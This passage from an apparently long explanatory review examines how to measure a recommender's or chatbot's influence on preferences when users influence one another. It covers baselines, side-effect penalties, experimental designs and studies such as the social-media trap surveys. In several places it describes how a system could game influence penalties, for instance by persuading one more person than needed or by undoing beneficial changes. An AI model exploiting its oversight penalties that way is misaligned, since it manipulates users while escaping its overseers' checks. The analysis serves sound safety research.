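Now suppose the system keeps repeating a message with the value 1 on an opinion scale, and everyone starts at 0. At each step, a user's new opinion is 0.1 times the message plus 0.9 times the group's previous average. Ana, the only person who doesn't use the system, adopts the group's previous average each time.

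After $t$ steps the users stand at $1-0.9^t$, and Ana is always one step behind them:

| Steps | Users' opinion | Ana's opinion | Difference | Share of the change that the difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 47% |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.344 | 0.066 | 16% |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.613 | 0.039 | 6% |
| 20 | 0.878 | 0.865 | 0.014 | 1.5% |

The user-level comparison is exact at the first step, before users have talked to one another. After 20 steps it shows almost no influence, although the system has moved nearly everyone's views most of the way toward its message.

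Carroll and colleagues' penalty doesn't solve the problem by adding up the differences over time. Over 20 steps, the user-level differences add up to 0.88, while the users' distances from where they would have been without the system add up to 12.1. The sum of the user-level differences can never exceed 1, however long the system runs. If the changed opinions keep producing extra clicks, a system with a long enough horizon will gain more from those clicks than it loses to the penalty.

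This example is extreme because Ana has no independence. People usually give some weight to their original opinions. Suppose every user gives a weight of 0.1 to her original opinion, 0.1 to the message and 0.8 to the group, while Ana gives 0.1 to her original opinion and 0.9 to the group. The users settle at 0.5 and Ana at 0.45. The difference is now permanent, but it is only a tenth of the system's total effect.

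### A consensus that includes people who never use the AI

In that example the system's message was fixed, but a chatbot's answers depend partly on what people already think, because its developers train it on what people write. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, analyse this case with the DeGroot model, a standard model of social learning in which people repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to.

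Each person starts with one noisy piece of evidence about an unknown number and gets no more evidence afterwards. At each step she updates her belief $p_i$, and the AI updates its output $a$:

$$p_i(t+1) = (1-b_i)\sum_j T_{ij}\,p_j(t) + b_i\,a(t)$$

$$a(t+1) = \rho\,a(t) + (1-\rho)\sum_i \alpha_i\,p_i(t)$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to person $j$, $b_i$ is how much person $i$ relies on the AI, and $\alpha_i$ is how much person $i$'s beliefs count in the AI's training. The number $\rho$ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower value means the AI updates faster.

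Acemoglu and colleagues prove that everyone's beliefs, and the AI's output, converge on a single value under the following conditions:

- Everyone can influence everyone else, at least through a chain of other people.
- Opinions do not simply go round in a cycle.
- Nobody relies on the AI alone.
- At least one person relies on it to some extent.

The proof does not require everyone to use the AI. A person with $b_i=0$ never consults it, yet she ends up with the same belief as everyone who does, because she listens to people who listen to it. Acemoglu and colleagues do not discuss non-users, and their formula for the final value assumes that everyone relies on the AI at least a little. But their convergence result implies that comparing users with non-users in the long run would show no influence. Ana's user-level baseline would differ slightly from the belief she reached as a user, because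 her own reliance on the AI affects the consensus. This difference would be tiny in a large population where nobody has unusual influence.

The AI may still have changed what everybody believes. Acemoglu and colleagues analyze a majority and a minority whose members listen mainly to their own group. Suppose the majority is twice as large as the minority, people are five times as likely to be connected to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, and the evidence averages 1 in the majority and 0 in the minority. Pooling all the evidence would give 0.667. Without an AI, both groups converge on 0.759, because majority members reinforce their views by repeating them to one another.

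Now suppose everyone has an AI that they weight at 0.2. The AI puts 90% of its training weight on the majority, and half of its output comes from current beliefs at each step. The equations then give a consensus of 0.824. The AI has moved the whole population 0.065 further from what the evidence supports, and a lone non-user has moved just as far.

Acemoglu and colleagues focus more on whether the AI brings people closer to the truth than on how far it moves them. They find that the answer depends on several things that comparing users with non-users wouldn't reveal. If the AI updates quickly, essentially no choice of training weights improves accuracy across all the plausible networks and patterns of use, but some choices do if it updates slowly enough. They prove this for a range of networks that includes strongly divided ones. An AI that strongly favours the majority always makes beliefs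 less accurate, and more so when the groups are more separate. One that favours the minority can help when the groups are moderately separate and people rely on it only a little, but it does harm when the groups mix freely, because it overcorrects, and when they hardly mix.

They also compare one global AI with specialised AIs, each trained on the group that knows most about its topic. Beliefs are more accurate on every topic with the specialised AIs than with no AI, and replacing them with a global AI makes beliefs less accurate on at least one topic.

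People in this model have no lasting view of their own and learn nothing new after the start. In Qiu and colleagues' lock-in model, by contrast, someone who ignored the AI and talked to nobody kept collecting evidence and reached the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues note that models in which some people stay attached to their opinions often end in lasting disagreement instead of consensus. In such a population, comparing users with non-users would show some of the AI's influence. The theorem also concerns the long run, so a difference could be visible for a while before everyone converged.

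### A norm that changes once a majority accepts it

In the examples so far, each additional user had some effect on the others, even if very small. Influence can also work through a threshold. Suppose that in a community of 100 people, asking a chatbot for relationship advice becomes normal once 51 people accept it, and a system has persuaded 70 people to accept it.

A user-level comparison would show that the system had changed the private opinions of those 70 people, but not that it had changed the norm. If the system had left out any one of them, 69 would still have accepted the practice, and it would still have become normal. For the other 30, whom the system had not persuaded, the comparison would show no change, even though they now live under a different norm. To see the system's effect on the norm, a designer would have to compare the outcome with one in which the system had left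 out at least 20 of the 70 at once.

Penalizing each action for its effect on everyone worked in the case of the friends who amplified one another's interest, but it doesn't work here, because no single person's treatment affects the norm for anyone. Who is responsible for the change is a separate question.

Threshold cases can also lead to overcounting. Suppose a norm changes once 51 people are persuaded. If the system persuaded exactly 51, leaving out any one of them would have prevented the change, so each of the 51 comparisons would include the whole effect. If it persuaded 52, none of the comparisons would include any effect. A system penalized for changing the norm could therefore reduce its penalty to zero by persuading one more person than necessary.

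Real norms probably change less abruptly, but the problem remains. Suppose the strength of the norm is $1/(1+e^{-20(s-0.5)})$, where $s$ is the share of people persuaded. This curve is S-shaped and steepest at $s=0.5$. With 70 of 100 people persuaded, the norm's strength is 0.98, and leaving out one person would lower it by 0.004. Adding this up over the 70 gives 0.27, so a user-by-user sum would leave out nearly three quarters of the change. With 50 people persuaded, the strength is 0.5, and leaving out one person would lower it by 0.05. Adding this up over the 50 gives 2.5, five times the actual change.

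*Social Influence in Social Advertising* (2012) distinguishes simple contagion, where each further signal from a friend has about the same effect as the last or slightly less, from complex contagion, where further signals have a more than proportional effect. The threshold models that Thomas Schelling and Mark Granovetter developed in the 1970s are examples of complex contagion. In one simulation in *Regression adjustments for estimating the global treatment effect in experiments with interference* (2018), a few treated neighbours have practically no influence on a person, but a large number have a measurable influence. In such cases, a small trial could find no spillover even though a full launch would cause a lot of it.

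### Effects that cancel out

A user-level penalty can also overstate influence. Suppose an AI tutor helps pupils with mathematics, and each pupil's enthusiasm for mathematics depends on how well she does compared with her classmates. If the whole class uses the tutor and everyone improves equally, nobody's position changes and enthusiasm stays the same. If only Ana had gone without the tutor, she would have fallen behind and her enthusiasm would have dropped by 1. A user-level penalty on changed preferences would therefore count an effect of 1 for Ana and for each of her classmates, although giving the tutor to the whole class has no total effect on enthusiasm.

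Backlash produces a milder form of the same result. In the equation for friends who influence one another, if $\beta$ is −0.5, people lose interest in politics when their friends talk about it. Everyone's interest then rises by 1/1.5 = 0.67 when the system serves the whole group. If the system left out only Ana, her interest would be −0.33. Comparing these two cases gives a change of 1 for Ana, which is 1.5 times the actual change. Similarly, comparing recipients with their untreated neighbours in the Kenyan cash-transfer experiment more than doubled the apparent effect.

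A system can change people's preferences while barely changing the average. Suppose it shows a campaign video to half of a community. Those people move by +1, and their enthusiasm moves the other half by −1. The average stays the same, but the community is now divided. A user-level comparison would show a change of 2 for each person who saw the video, since without it she would have moved by −1 like the others, and no change for those who didn't see it. The population baseline gives the correct changes of +1 and −1, provided that the designer calculates each person's change before averaging.

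### Baselines that start from the present

All these comparisons assume the designer can estimate what people would be like if the system had never acted on anyone. In practice, the comparison often starts after the system has been running for some time.

Farquhar and colleagues' three default courses all begin from the state of the world at the time of the decision, although the fixed-state version in their simulation used users' initial preferences. Starting from the present suits their purpose of removing the incentive to change people, because today's action can't alter the past. But measuring how far the system has already changed people requires an earlier starting point.

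Suppose the platform that repeated its message introduces a penalty after 20 steps, when users' opinions stand at 0.878, and continues for another 20 steps, by which point they reach 0.985. The designer's baseline is where opinions would be if the system had stopped at step 20. Because users take their opinions from one another, they would have stayed at 0.878. The measured influence is therefore 0.107, about a ninth of the real total. Although the designer compared the whole population with a world where the system treats nobody, the penalty misses most of the influence because the comparison started too late.

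The delay would matter less if people tended to return to their original views. When users gave 0.1 of their weight to their original opinion, their opinions settled at 0.5. If the system then stopped and users gave the other 0.9 to the group, their opinions would fall to 0.06 within 20 steps, so a baseline that started from the present would soon be close to the right answer.

The same difficulty arises in research on robots and other agents that learn by trial and error. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) study penalties for side effects, meaning disruption that an agent causes while doing its task. They compare three baselines, which differ in the problems they create or avoid. The table applies them to the platform with the repeated message, 20 steps after it starts.

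| Baseline | What the designer compares users with | Influence at step 20 | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Users before the system arrived | 0.878 | Also counts changes that the system did not cause |
| Inaction from the start | Users if the system had never acted | 0.878 | Rewards the system for undoing good changes |
| Stepwise inaction | Users if the system had skipped only its last action | 0.014 | Treats the results of all earlier actions as normal |

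Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first problem with a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a customer. An agent that must keep everything as it was at the start has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because the starting state can't be restored once the customer eats it. A recommender with the same baseline might try to stop Ana from developing an interest prompted by an election or a book. However, this baseline does capture the influence that reaches her through her friends. The comparison with initial preferences in Carroll and colleagues' penalty would too, provided someone recorded those preferences before the system served anyone.

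The second problem arises when an agent is rewarded for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase is intact. The agent can avoid this by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. Similarly, if a system helped a group of friends quit smoking, a penalty measured against how they would have behaved without it would continue for as long as they didn't smoke. The system would have a reason to get them to start again.

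Stepwise inaction avoids this because it penalizes each change only once, when the change happens. But it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the conveyor belt, the vase is still intact a moment later. By the time it breaks, the comparison starts from a state where the vase was already heading for the edge, so the breakage looks like something that would have happened anyway. Krakovna and colleagues reduce this problem by predicting what would happen from both the present state and the baseline state if the agent did nothing, then comparing the two predictions.

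For a platform, those predictions would have to include other people. Suppose the system shows Ana a video today and she persuades Ben next week. A prediction about Ana alone would leave Ben out, and once she has persuaded him, the designer would compute Ben's baseline from a state that already includes his new opinion.

### Baselines learned from people the system has already served

A designer who has no record of people before the system arrived has to infer their natural preferences from data. Carroll and colleagues did this with simulated ten-step histories of users served by a mixture of earlier recommenders. Their simulated users did not influence one another, so other people's histories couldn't distort the result.

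On a real platform, the estimated baseline could include the system's influence through friends. Suppose the logs for the friends with $\beta=0.8$ come from a time when the system served nearly everyone and sometimes happened to recommend nothing political to a user for long periods. Those users' interest would still have risen to about 4 because of their friends. A model trained on these logs would learn that people naturally develop an interest of 4 when the system leaves them alone. It would then attribute a change of only 1 to any new recommender that raised interest to 5.

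More data of the same kind wouldn't help. Carroll and colleagues hope that data from many different recommenders will allow such a model to make good predictions about new ones. The model could learn from this data how users respond to different recommendations, but every user in the logs lived among people whom recommenders had already influenced. To estimate the population baseline, the model would have to extrapolate beyond its data.

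The usual checks would not reveal the error either. When Carroll and colleagues gave their model a wrong assumption about how users choose, it predicted their choices less accurately, so a designer could notice the mistake. But a model that mistakes friends' influence for natural change could still predict the choices of new users from the same platform well, because those users have the same sort of friends.

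The errors can build up if a platform uses each version of its recommender as the default for judging the next. Suppose no new version may move a user by more than 0.1 from where she would have been under the old one. The platform launches ten versions, each adding a push of 0.1 towards politics, and each passes because a user-level test measures a shift of 0.1. But with $\beta=0.8$, each version moves the population by 0.5, so ten launches raise everyone's interest in politics by 5.

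### When a user-level penalty is accurate

The penalty measures the system's full effect on a user if treating other people would not have changed her unless the system treated her too. This can be true even when users influence one another, as with the discussion group that Ana could join only through the system. The penalty is also roughly right when spillover is weak. If $\beta$ is 0.05, it misses 5% of the change, which is probably less than the error in estimating anyone's preferences.

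The number of people the system serves matters as well. Here are the results for the friends with $\beta=0.8$ when the system serves different shares of a large group:

| Share of people served | Interest of those served | Interest of those not served | Share of the change in a served user that the penalty misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.04 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 5% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 17% |
| 50% | 3 | 2 | 67% |
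| 100% | 5 | 4 | 80% |

A penalty that works well in a small pilot can therefore be badly wrong after a full launch, even if the system and its users behave exactly as before. The hospital experiment, where few patients used the chatbot and physicians' other patients showed no measurable change, is closer to the top of this table than the bottom. The comparison can also be accurate soon after launch, before influence has spread. Later, a baseline that starts from the present can work, but only if earlier changes have faded.

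An inaccurate penalty may still prevent collective influence. If it stops the system from pushing Ana, Ben and everyone else towards politics, they have no change to pass on to one another. Whether it does depends on what the system gains from pushing them. Suppose each point of interest brings the platform 0.5 clicks, and the penalty subtracts the equivalent of 1 click per point. If the system learns by changing one user's recommendations at a time, it won't push Ana, because that gains 0.5 clicks and the penalty is 1. If the platform instead compares whole versions of the system, each serving a separate population, the version that pushes everyone gains 2.5 clicks per user because users also influence one another. The penalty is still only 1, so the platform will choose that version.

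Glaeser and colleagues advise researchers to estimate an effect at the level of the policy they want to judge. City-level data, for example, would miss how a national crime policy affects one city through another. The same advice applies here. If the platform counts its gains over the whole population, a user-level penalty would have to exceed 2.5 clicks per point to deter the system, five times what would be enough if friends did not influence one another. No user-level penalty would deter a system that leaves Ana's preferences unchanged and influences Ben through the clips she forwards.

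## How can the effect on one user be told apart from the effect on everyone?

In an ordinary test that treats half of a platform's users, everyone is surrounded by the same mixture of treated and untreated people, so the test can't show what would happen to anyone if the mixture changed. To find that out, experimenters have to vary the mixture, usually by randomising communities, weeks or whole copies of a platform instead of single users.

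| Design | What the experimenter randomises | What it estimates | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage randomisation | The share of each community that gets the system, then which members get it | Direct, spillover and total effects at each share tested | Communities don't influence one another |
| Clusters or countries | Which whole communities get the system | The total effect, without its two parts | Communities don't influence one another |
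| Parallel worlds | Which sealed copy of the platform a newcomer enters | The total effect of a feature, and how far outcomes vary by luck | Nothing passes between copies |
| Separate training data | Which version each user gets, with each version learning only from its own users | The effect of a version that lives off its own data | Users don't influence one another directly |
| Switching on and off | The weeks in which the whole system runs | The total effect | Each week's effects fade before the next |
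| Staggered roll-out | The order in which communities get the system | The effect of having it earlier, and how untreated people change as it spreads | Communities don't influence one another, and would have developed alike without the system |

### Varying how many people the system serves

Suppose Ana's platform covers many separate towns of people like her. Her own treatment raises her interest in politics by 2, and other people's treatment raises it by up to 3, in proportion to the share of her town that gets the system. The experimenters randomly choose this share for each town, and then randomly choose who in the town gets the system.

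| Share of the town served | Average interest, untreated | Average interest, treated |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | – |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 4.7 |

The direct effect is the gap between the columns, which is 2. The spillover effect is the rise down the untreated column, which is 1.5 at half coverage and 2.7 at 90%. The total effect is the difference between the top-left and bottom-right cells. An ordinary test gives only one row, and never the first, which contains the population baseline. The Kenyan cash-transfer experiment was a simple version of this design, with coverage of either zero or half.

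The design measures spillover only at the shares the experimenters tried. If a norm changes once 51% of a town accepts it, towns at 0% and 40% will look the same, and the experimenters may conclude there is no spillover.

*Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (Fang and Forastiere, 2025) uses the term *partial interference* for the assumption that a person's outcome depends only on treatments within her own cluster. It describes this as often a conservative choice when researchers have clustered data but don't know who is connected to whom. For users of one online platform, it is a strong assumption. Suppose experimenters give the system to everyone in half the towns and no one in the rest, and a fifth of the influence on each person comes from other towns. Average interest is then 4.7 in the treated towns and 0.3 in the others, so the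 estimated total effect is 4.4 instead of 5. The untreated towns no longer show what people would be like without the system.

Larger clusters reduce spillover between groups, but there are fewer of them to compare. A hundred million users in 20 countries can amount to little more than 20 observations if outcomes within each country rise and fall together. Even without contact between users, spillover can occur between countries when one recommender learns from all of them, as the recent-content experiment suggested.

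*Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (Su and Yan, 2026) describes how LinkedIn forms clusters when users don't fall into natural groups such as towns. To measure how a new way of ranking viewers' feeds affects the people who write the posts, LinkedIn groups each writer with viewers who interact with her. It then tries to give all of one writer's viewers the new feed and all of another's the old one. The writers themselves stay untreated, so the difference between the two sets of writers is a spillover effect. That effect is the gap between the two baselines, at least for influence from direct contacts.

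Most viewers follow several writers, so the clusters overlap. Under LinkedIn's earlier method, about 30% of writers' interactions were with viewers on the wrong version. Dropping every writer above 20% removed 85% of the writers but lowered the overall share only to 28.7%, because the dropped writers' viewers kept interacting with the remaining writers. The new method drops the writers with the highest shares a few at a time and reassigns their viewers, which brings the overall share below 10%. It also leaves out the 0.1% of writers with the largest audiences. Su and Yan reweight their results to represent all writers, but they have little evidence about the very largest, who may matter most for how tastes spread.

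### Separate copies, separate data and separate weeks

The Music Lab is the clearest example of parallel worlds. It also measured how much worlds with the same rules differ by chance, which no other design in the table is built to do. But its songs were unknown and its visitors mostly did not know one another. Copies of a chatbot would not stay separate, because people assigned to different copies would still meet at work.

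Giving each version its own training data deals with the symbiosis bias described by Jeunen and by Brennan and colleagues, in which each algorithm learns partly from data the other collected. It doesn't stop friends in different test groups from influencing each other. It also changes what the experimenters are testing, because a recommender that learns from 5% of users may be worse than it would be after a full launch. A small test can therefore underrate a version that needs a lot of data.

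With a *switchback*, the platform turns the system on for everyone in some weeks and off for everyone in others. Nobody has to draw boundaries between communities, and Fang and Forastiere note that the design suits a comparison of all treated with none treated. The difficulty is carry-over. Take the friends with $\beta=0.8$, and suppose that friends' influence takes a week to arrive:

$$y_t = z_t + 0.8\,y_{t-1}$$

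Suppose average interest changes gradually and would settle at 5 if the system ran permanently. If experimenters instead switch the system on and off in alternate weeks, average interest is 2.78 in the on weeks and 2.22 in the off weeks, so they measure an effect of 0.56. With 20-week periods, they would measure 4.9 if they compared only the last week of each period, but ten rounds on and off would take nearly eight years. These switchback experiments work well for delivery times or prices but poorly for preferences, which may not return to where they were.

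A staggered roll-out launches the system in some towns before others. As its coverage of Ana's platform grows from 5% to 50% to 95%, the gap between treated and untreated users stays at 2, but the average among the untreated rises from 0.15 to 1.5 to 2.85. The platform can detect this rise by tracking its untreated users. An election during the launch could produce the same rise, so the towns should get the system in random order and be compared with one another in the same week. Once the last town has the system, no comparison group remains.

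### Estimating the total effect from averages over time

Shirani and Bayati (2023), in *Causal Message Passing for Experiments with Unknown and General Network Interference*, propose a method for experimenters who don't know who influences whom. It borrows mathematics for large systems in which each part receives many small signals from the others. If each person receives many small influences, the details of the network average out, and the population's mean outcome follows a simple rule from one period to the next. The simplest version is

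$$\bar Y_t = \lambda\,\pi_t + \xi\,\bar Y_{t-1} + \gamma\,\pi_t\,\bar Y_{t-1}$$

where $\bar Y_t$ is the average outcome, $\pi_t$ is the share of people treated, and $\lambda$, $\xi$ and $\gamma$ are numbers to estimate. The experimenters fit the rule to the averages in their test. They then run it forward twice, with everyone treated and with nobody treated, and the difference is the total effect.

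The example of the friends with $\beta=0.8$ shows why this can work. Suppose interest starts at 0, the platform treats half of them each week, and $\gamma$ is zero. Average interest is 0.5 after one week, which gives $\lambda=1$, and 0.9 after two, which gives $\xi=0.8$. With everyone treated, the rule settles at $1/(1-0.8)=5$, the right answer. The difference between treated and untreated users is 1 in both weeks, so it can't show the effect of treating everyone.

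Something other than spillover could produce the same two averages. If friends had no influence on one another, and a news event added 0.4 to everyone's interest in the second week, the averages would again be 0.5 and 0.9, but the true total effect would be 1. Experimenters can guard against this by varying the share of users treated over a longer test, because spillover should follow those changes and news should not. The rule also has to hold beyond the shares they tried. A test that stopped at 40% would miss a norm that flips at 51%. The assumption of many small influences may also fail when one celebrity sways millions.

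### When some of the users are AI agents

A platform's average can hide what happens to its human users if some accounts are AI agents posing as people. Overman, Shirani and Bayati (2026), in *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems*, extend the method to this case. The platform doesn't know which accounts are human, but it has a probability for each, perhaps from software that detects bots. The method has three steps:

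1. Form groups of accounts that differ in their average probability of being human and in how much treatment they received, and record each group's average outcome over time.
2. Fit one rule to all the groups, with separate baseline levels and direct effects for humans and AI agents.
3. Run the rule forward with everyone treated and with nobody treated, and read off the outcome for a group that is entirely human.

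Nobody has to label a single account correctly. If groups with more humans respond differently, the difference between groups shows how humans respond.

The researchers tested the new method on a simulated dating forum with 200 users, half of them bots. The treatment replaced one of the four discussion threads in a user's feed with a story about a couple who had met on the platform, and the outcome was how many of the four the user replied to or liked. Over ten runs, the treatment raised human activity by 0.505 and lowered bot activity by 0.418, so the average across all accounts rose by only 0.043. Methods that estimate the average effect gave estimates near zero. The new method's estimates for humans were off by 0.037 on average when the bot detector was fairly accurate.

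The test conditions favored the method. One language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played every user. The prompts told the "humans" that success stories motivated them and told the bots that positive posts seemed naive, so the prompts built in the opposite responses. The detector's estimate of the overall share of humans was also exactly right. The fitted rule gives every group the same spillover term, even though the underlying model lets humans and bots respond differently to other accounts. If people are more easily swayed by other accounts than bots are, the estimate for humans will be wrong.

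The comparison also keeps the AI agents in both imagined worlds, so it can estimate how a new feature affects people who share a platform with them. A designer would need a different experiment to learn what those people would be like without the agents.

### Leaving alone and leaving together

The best evidence that the two baselines can give opposite answers comes from a study of what people would pay to be without a platform. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024; *American Economic Review*, 2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues studied US college students who used TikTok or Instagram. After exclusions, they had 371 TikTok users, 235 Instagram users and, as a comparison group, 272 users of navigation apps. They also surveyed students who did not use the app in question, 336 for TikTok and 25 for Instagram.

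The researchers told students that they might be selected to give up the app for four weeks, with screenshots as proof. A computer would draw an offer, and a student would get that offer only if she had said she would accept less. Asking for more than she really needed could not raise her payment and might cost her the deal, so it paid to be honest. She answered in three situations:

1. She alone leaves, and everyone else at her university stays.
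2. The researchers have already asked all participating students to leave in return for money, and she decides whether to leave too.
3. She chooses for everybody. Either all participating students leave, including her, or nobody does.

In the third situation she could ask for money to accept the shutdown, or give up money to bring it about.

| Average valuation of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
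|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| Leaving after the others have been asked | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| Everyone leaves | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Everyone else leaves (students who don't use the app) | Would pay $65 | Would pay $39 |

The signs can differ because the two questions have different baselines. Let a student's well-being be $0 when nobody around her uses TikTok. When everyone uses it, the average user is at −$24. If she alone stopped using it, she would lose another $55 and be at −$79. She is better off using the app than being the only one without it, but worse off than if it did not exist. In the terms used for Ana, the direct effect of TikTok on her well-being is +$55, the spillover effect is −$79 and the total effect is −$24. Someone who asked each user whether she would rather keep the app would conclude that it benefits her.

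Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call this a *product market trap* in *Product market traps in social media*. They found that among users who wished the platform did not exist, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% gave for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. They also point out that a company can profit from making life without its product worse. The second row of the table shows why students can't easily leave together. Even after the researchers had asked everyone else to leave, the average user still wanted to be paid to leave too.

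About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the app's existence, compared with 46% of Instagram users. The median Instagram user valued that app's existence at $10. When asked directly in a survey, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the platform. The two measures rank the apps differently as traps, but by either measure a large group of each app's users is trapped. Only 5% wanted a world without navigation apps, and the average value of those apps stayed positive when everyone would lose them, so the method doesn't produce negative results for every product.

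The results are also uncertain because of who answered and what they believed. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part. Among those who refused the Instagram study, 39% preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. The campus-wide shutdown never happened because it depended on recruiting two-thirds of a campus's students, which the researchers never managed. They admit that their wording may have come close to deception. Students in the Instagram study put the chance of a shutdown at about 45%, and those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence less. Friends elsewhere would have stayed on the app after a shutdown, so the researchers regard their negative estimates as conservative.

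The study measures how much students want a platform to exist, not how the platform changed what they want. The students were also already used to the platform existing, and a student who had never lived in a world with TikTok might have set a different price.

In January 2025, when a US ban on TikTok seemed likely, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues ran a follow-up study, *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (2025). They asked 900 young American TikTok users how much they would need to be paid to give up another app. The messaging app Snapchat was a substitute for TikTok only when friends had to leave too. If only the respondent left TikTok, about as many valued Snapchat less as valued it more. If the ban removed everybody, the share who valued Snapchat more was 14.8 percentage points higher than the share who valued it less.

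The same researchers followed more than 800 University of Chicago students who agreed to limit TikTok and Instagram together for two weeks. Of the time they cut, 86% went to other social apps, compared with 9% to 41% in earlier studies that took single users off a platform. The study had no randomised control group, and two of the researchers, Bursztyn and Matthew Gentzkow, hold shares in Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media and supplied data for the study.

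### The control group in the 2020 election experiments

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the large experiments that academic researchers ran with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, around the 2020 US presidential election. For three months, some users saw posts in reverse chronological order, while a control group kept the usual feed ranked by an algorithm. The chronological group spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not change detectably.

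Almost all the friends of people in both groups still had the ranked feed, so the posts that reached the chronological group came from people whose reading and posting habits the algorithm had shaped. The experiment therefore estimated the effect of changing one person's feed while the algorithm still ranked everyone else's. A finding of no difference in attitudes is equally consistent with an algorithm that has no effect on politics and one that has a large effect on everyone, including both groups.

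Another experiment in the same project paid people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks, and it has the same limit. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) illustrates this limit with the example of Alice. Researchers assign her to quit while her best friends remain heavy users. The habits the platform has given them still affect her, and if they rarely meet offline, she may become lonely. Quitting would then look harmful, even though her loneliness comes from her friends' use.

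The control group in the feed experiment also saw an unusual version of the algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues argued in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to limit false claims about voter fraud, and that these reduced misinformation in the ranked feed during the experiment. Readers could then wrongly conclude that the ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed. Random assignment still makes the comparison between the two groups fair, but it compares the chronological feed with the algorithm as it was during those weeks. The measures probably affected the chronological group too, because their friends saw less misinformation and so had less to share.

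### Scoring conversations one at a time

Chatbot companies can look for harmful influence without a control group by analysing conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to find out how often a conversation could lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgements that aren't their own or act against their values. The researchers used software that rated each conversation from "none" to "severe" and let them see patterns without reading anyone's messages.

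Severe cases were rare, at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for distorted beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic's summary. Mild cases occurred in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The rate of potential harm was about 9.5% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and close to zero in those about software development. Users rated potentially harmful conversations more highly than average at the time, but less highly when they seemed to have acted on the chatbot's judgements or scripts.

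Another Claude model rated the conversations, and the researchers checked its ratings against human judgements. They say that privacy rules limited them to single transcripts, so they mainly measured the potential for harm. An audit like this doesn't estimate a baseline, so it can't show whether a user would have reached the same belief with a friend's encouragement. It also scores a conversation by what happens to the person typing.

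The most common pattern among the distorted actions in the audit was a complete script for a message to a romantic interest or relative, which users often appeared to send word for word. Such a message could also influence the recipient, who may never have used a chatbot, but the audit counts only the sender. An audit would also miss a norm that changed through many mild conversations, because each conversation could seem acceptable on its own.

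The study found that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations that users had chosen to rate. Anthropic says it can't tell whether people were changing, different people were giving feedback, or better models had left fewer ordinary failures to complain about. It suggests following users over many conversations as a next step. That would show gradual change in one person, but the data still wouldn't include her friends.

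### When nobody is left to compare

Every design that estimates a total effect needs some people whom the system has not reached, directly or through others. Such people become scarce soon after a successful launch. In the Facebook voting experiment, 98% of users got the message with faces. People who refuse a widely used system are unusual, and they live among its users. Their outcomes measure $Y(0;\mathbf{1})$ for an unrepresentative sample, and no amount of their data gives $Y(0;\mathbf{0})$. Statistical adjustment can't solve this, because it needs comparable people whom the system has not reached.

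Switching the system off for everyone would create the missing condition, but the system would already have shaped people's preferences. The closest case was the American ban in January 2025, when TikTok was down for about 14 hours. At the universities in the collective-trap study, the researchers planned only to take one app away from the students of one campus for a month, but they could not recruit enough students.

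The remaining comparisons are with other places and earlier years. The Stack Overflow study used sites in Russia and China, where ChatGPT was officially unavailable. But people there could read what the rest of the world was writing, and governments that restrict such services differ from others in many other ways. Comparing with 2021 counts everything else that has happened since as an effect of chatbots.

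A platform with a billion users can measure a direct effect very precisely because each user is an observation. But a study of which norms or opinions a society would have arrived at without the system has only one observation, the society itself. Even a perfectly isolated country would add only one more. The Music Lab researchers could measure the role of luck only because they had eight worlds to compare.

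## Can the baseline be set for the whole population?

A designer can extend a user-level baseline to the whole population by asking what everyone would be like if the same default policy served them all. The path-specific objective, which trains a system as if preferences had taken their default course, needs little change for this. Estimating this default population and justifying its use as a standard are harder.

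### Two users, one of them protected

Suppose Ana influences Ben, but he doesn't influence her. Ana's interest in politics equals the system's push towards her. Ben's interest equals the push towards him plus 0.8 times Ana's interest. Each point of interest earns one click, the default is no push, and the system maximises their total clicks. The table shows how much its training score rises when it pushes one of them by 1.

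| Preferences the designer fills in with default values | Gain from pushing Ana | Gain from pushing Ben |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 1 |
| Ana's, but only when scoring her own clicks | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ana's, wherever anything depends on them | 0 | 1 |
| Both users', each from a user-level baseline | 0.8 | 0 |
| Both users', from one default policy for both | 0 | 0 |

If the designer treats only Ana's preferences as delicate and corrects only her clicks, the system still gains 0.8 by shifting her preferences, because this also shifts Ben's and his clicks count in full.

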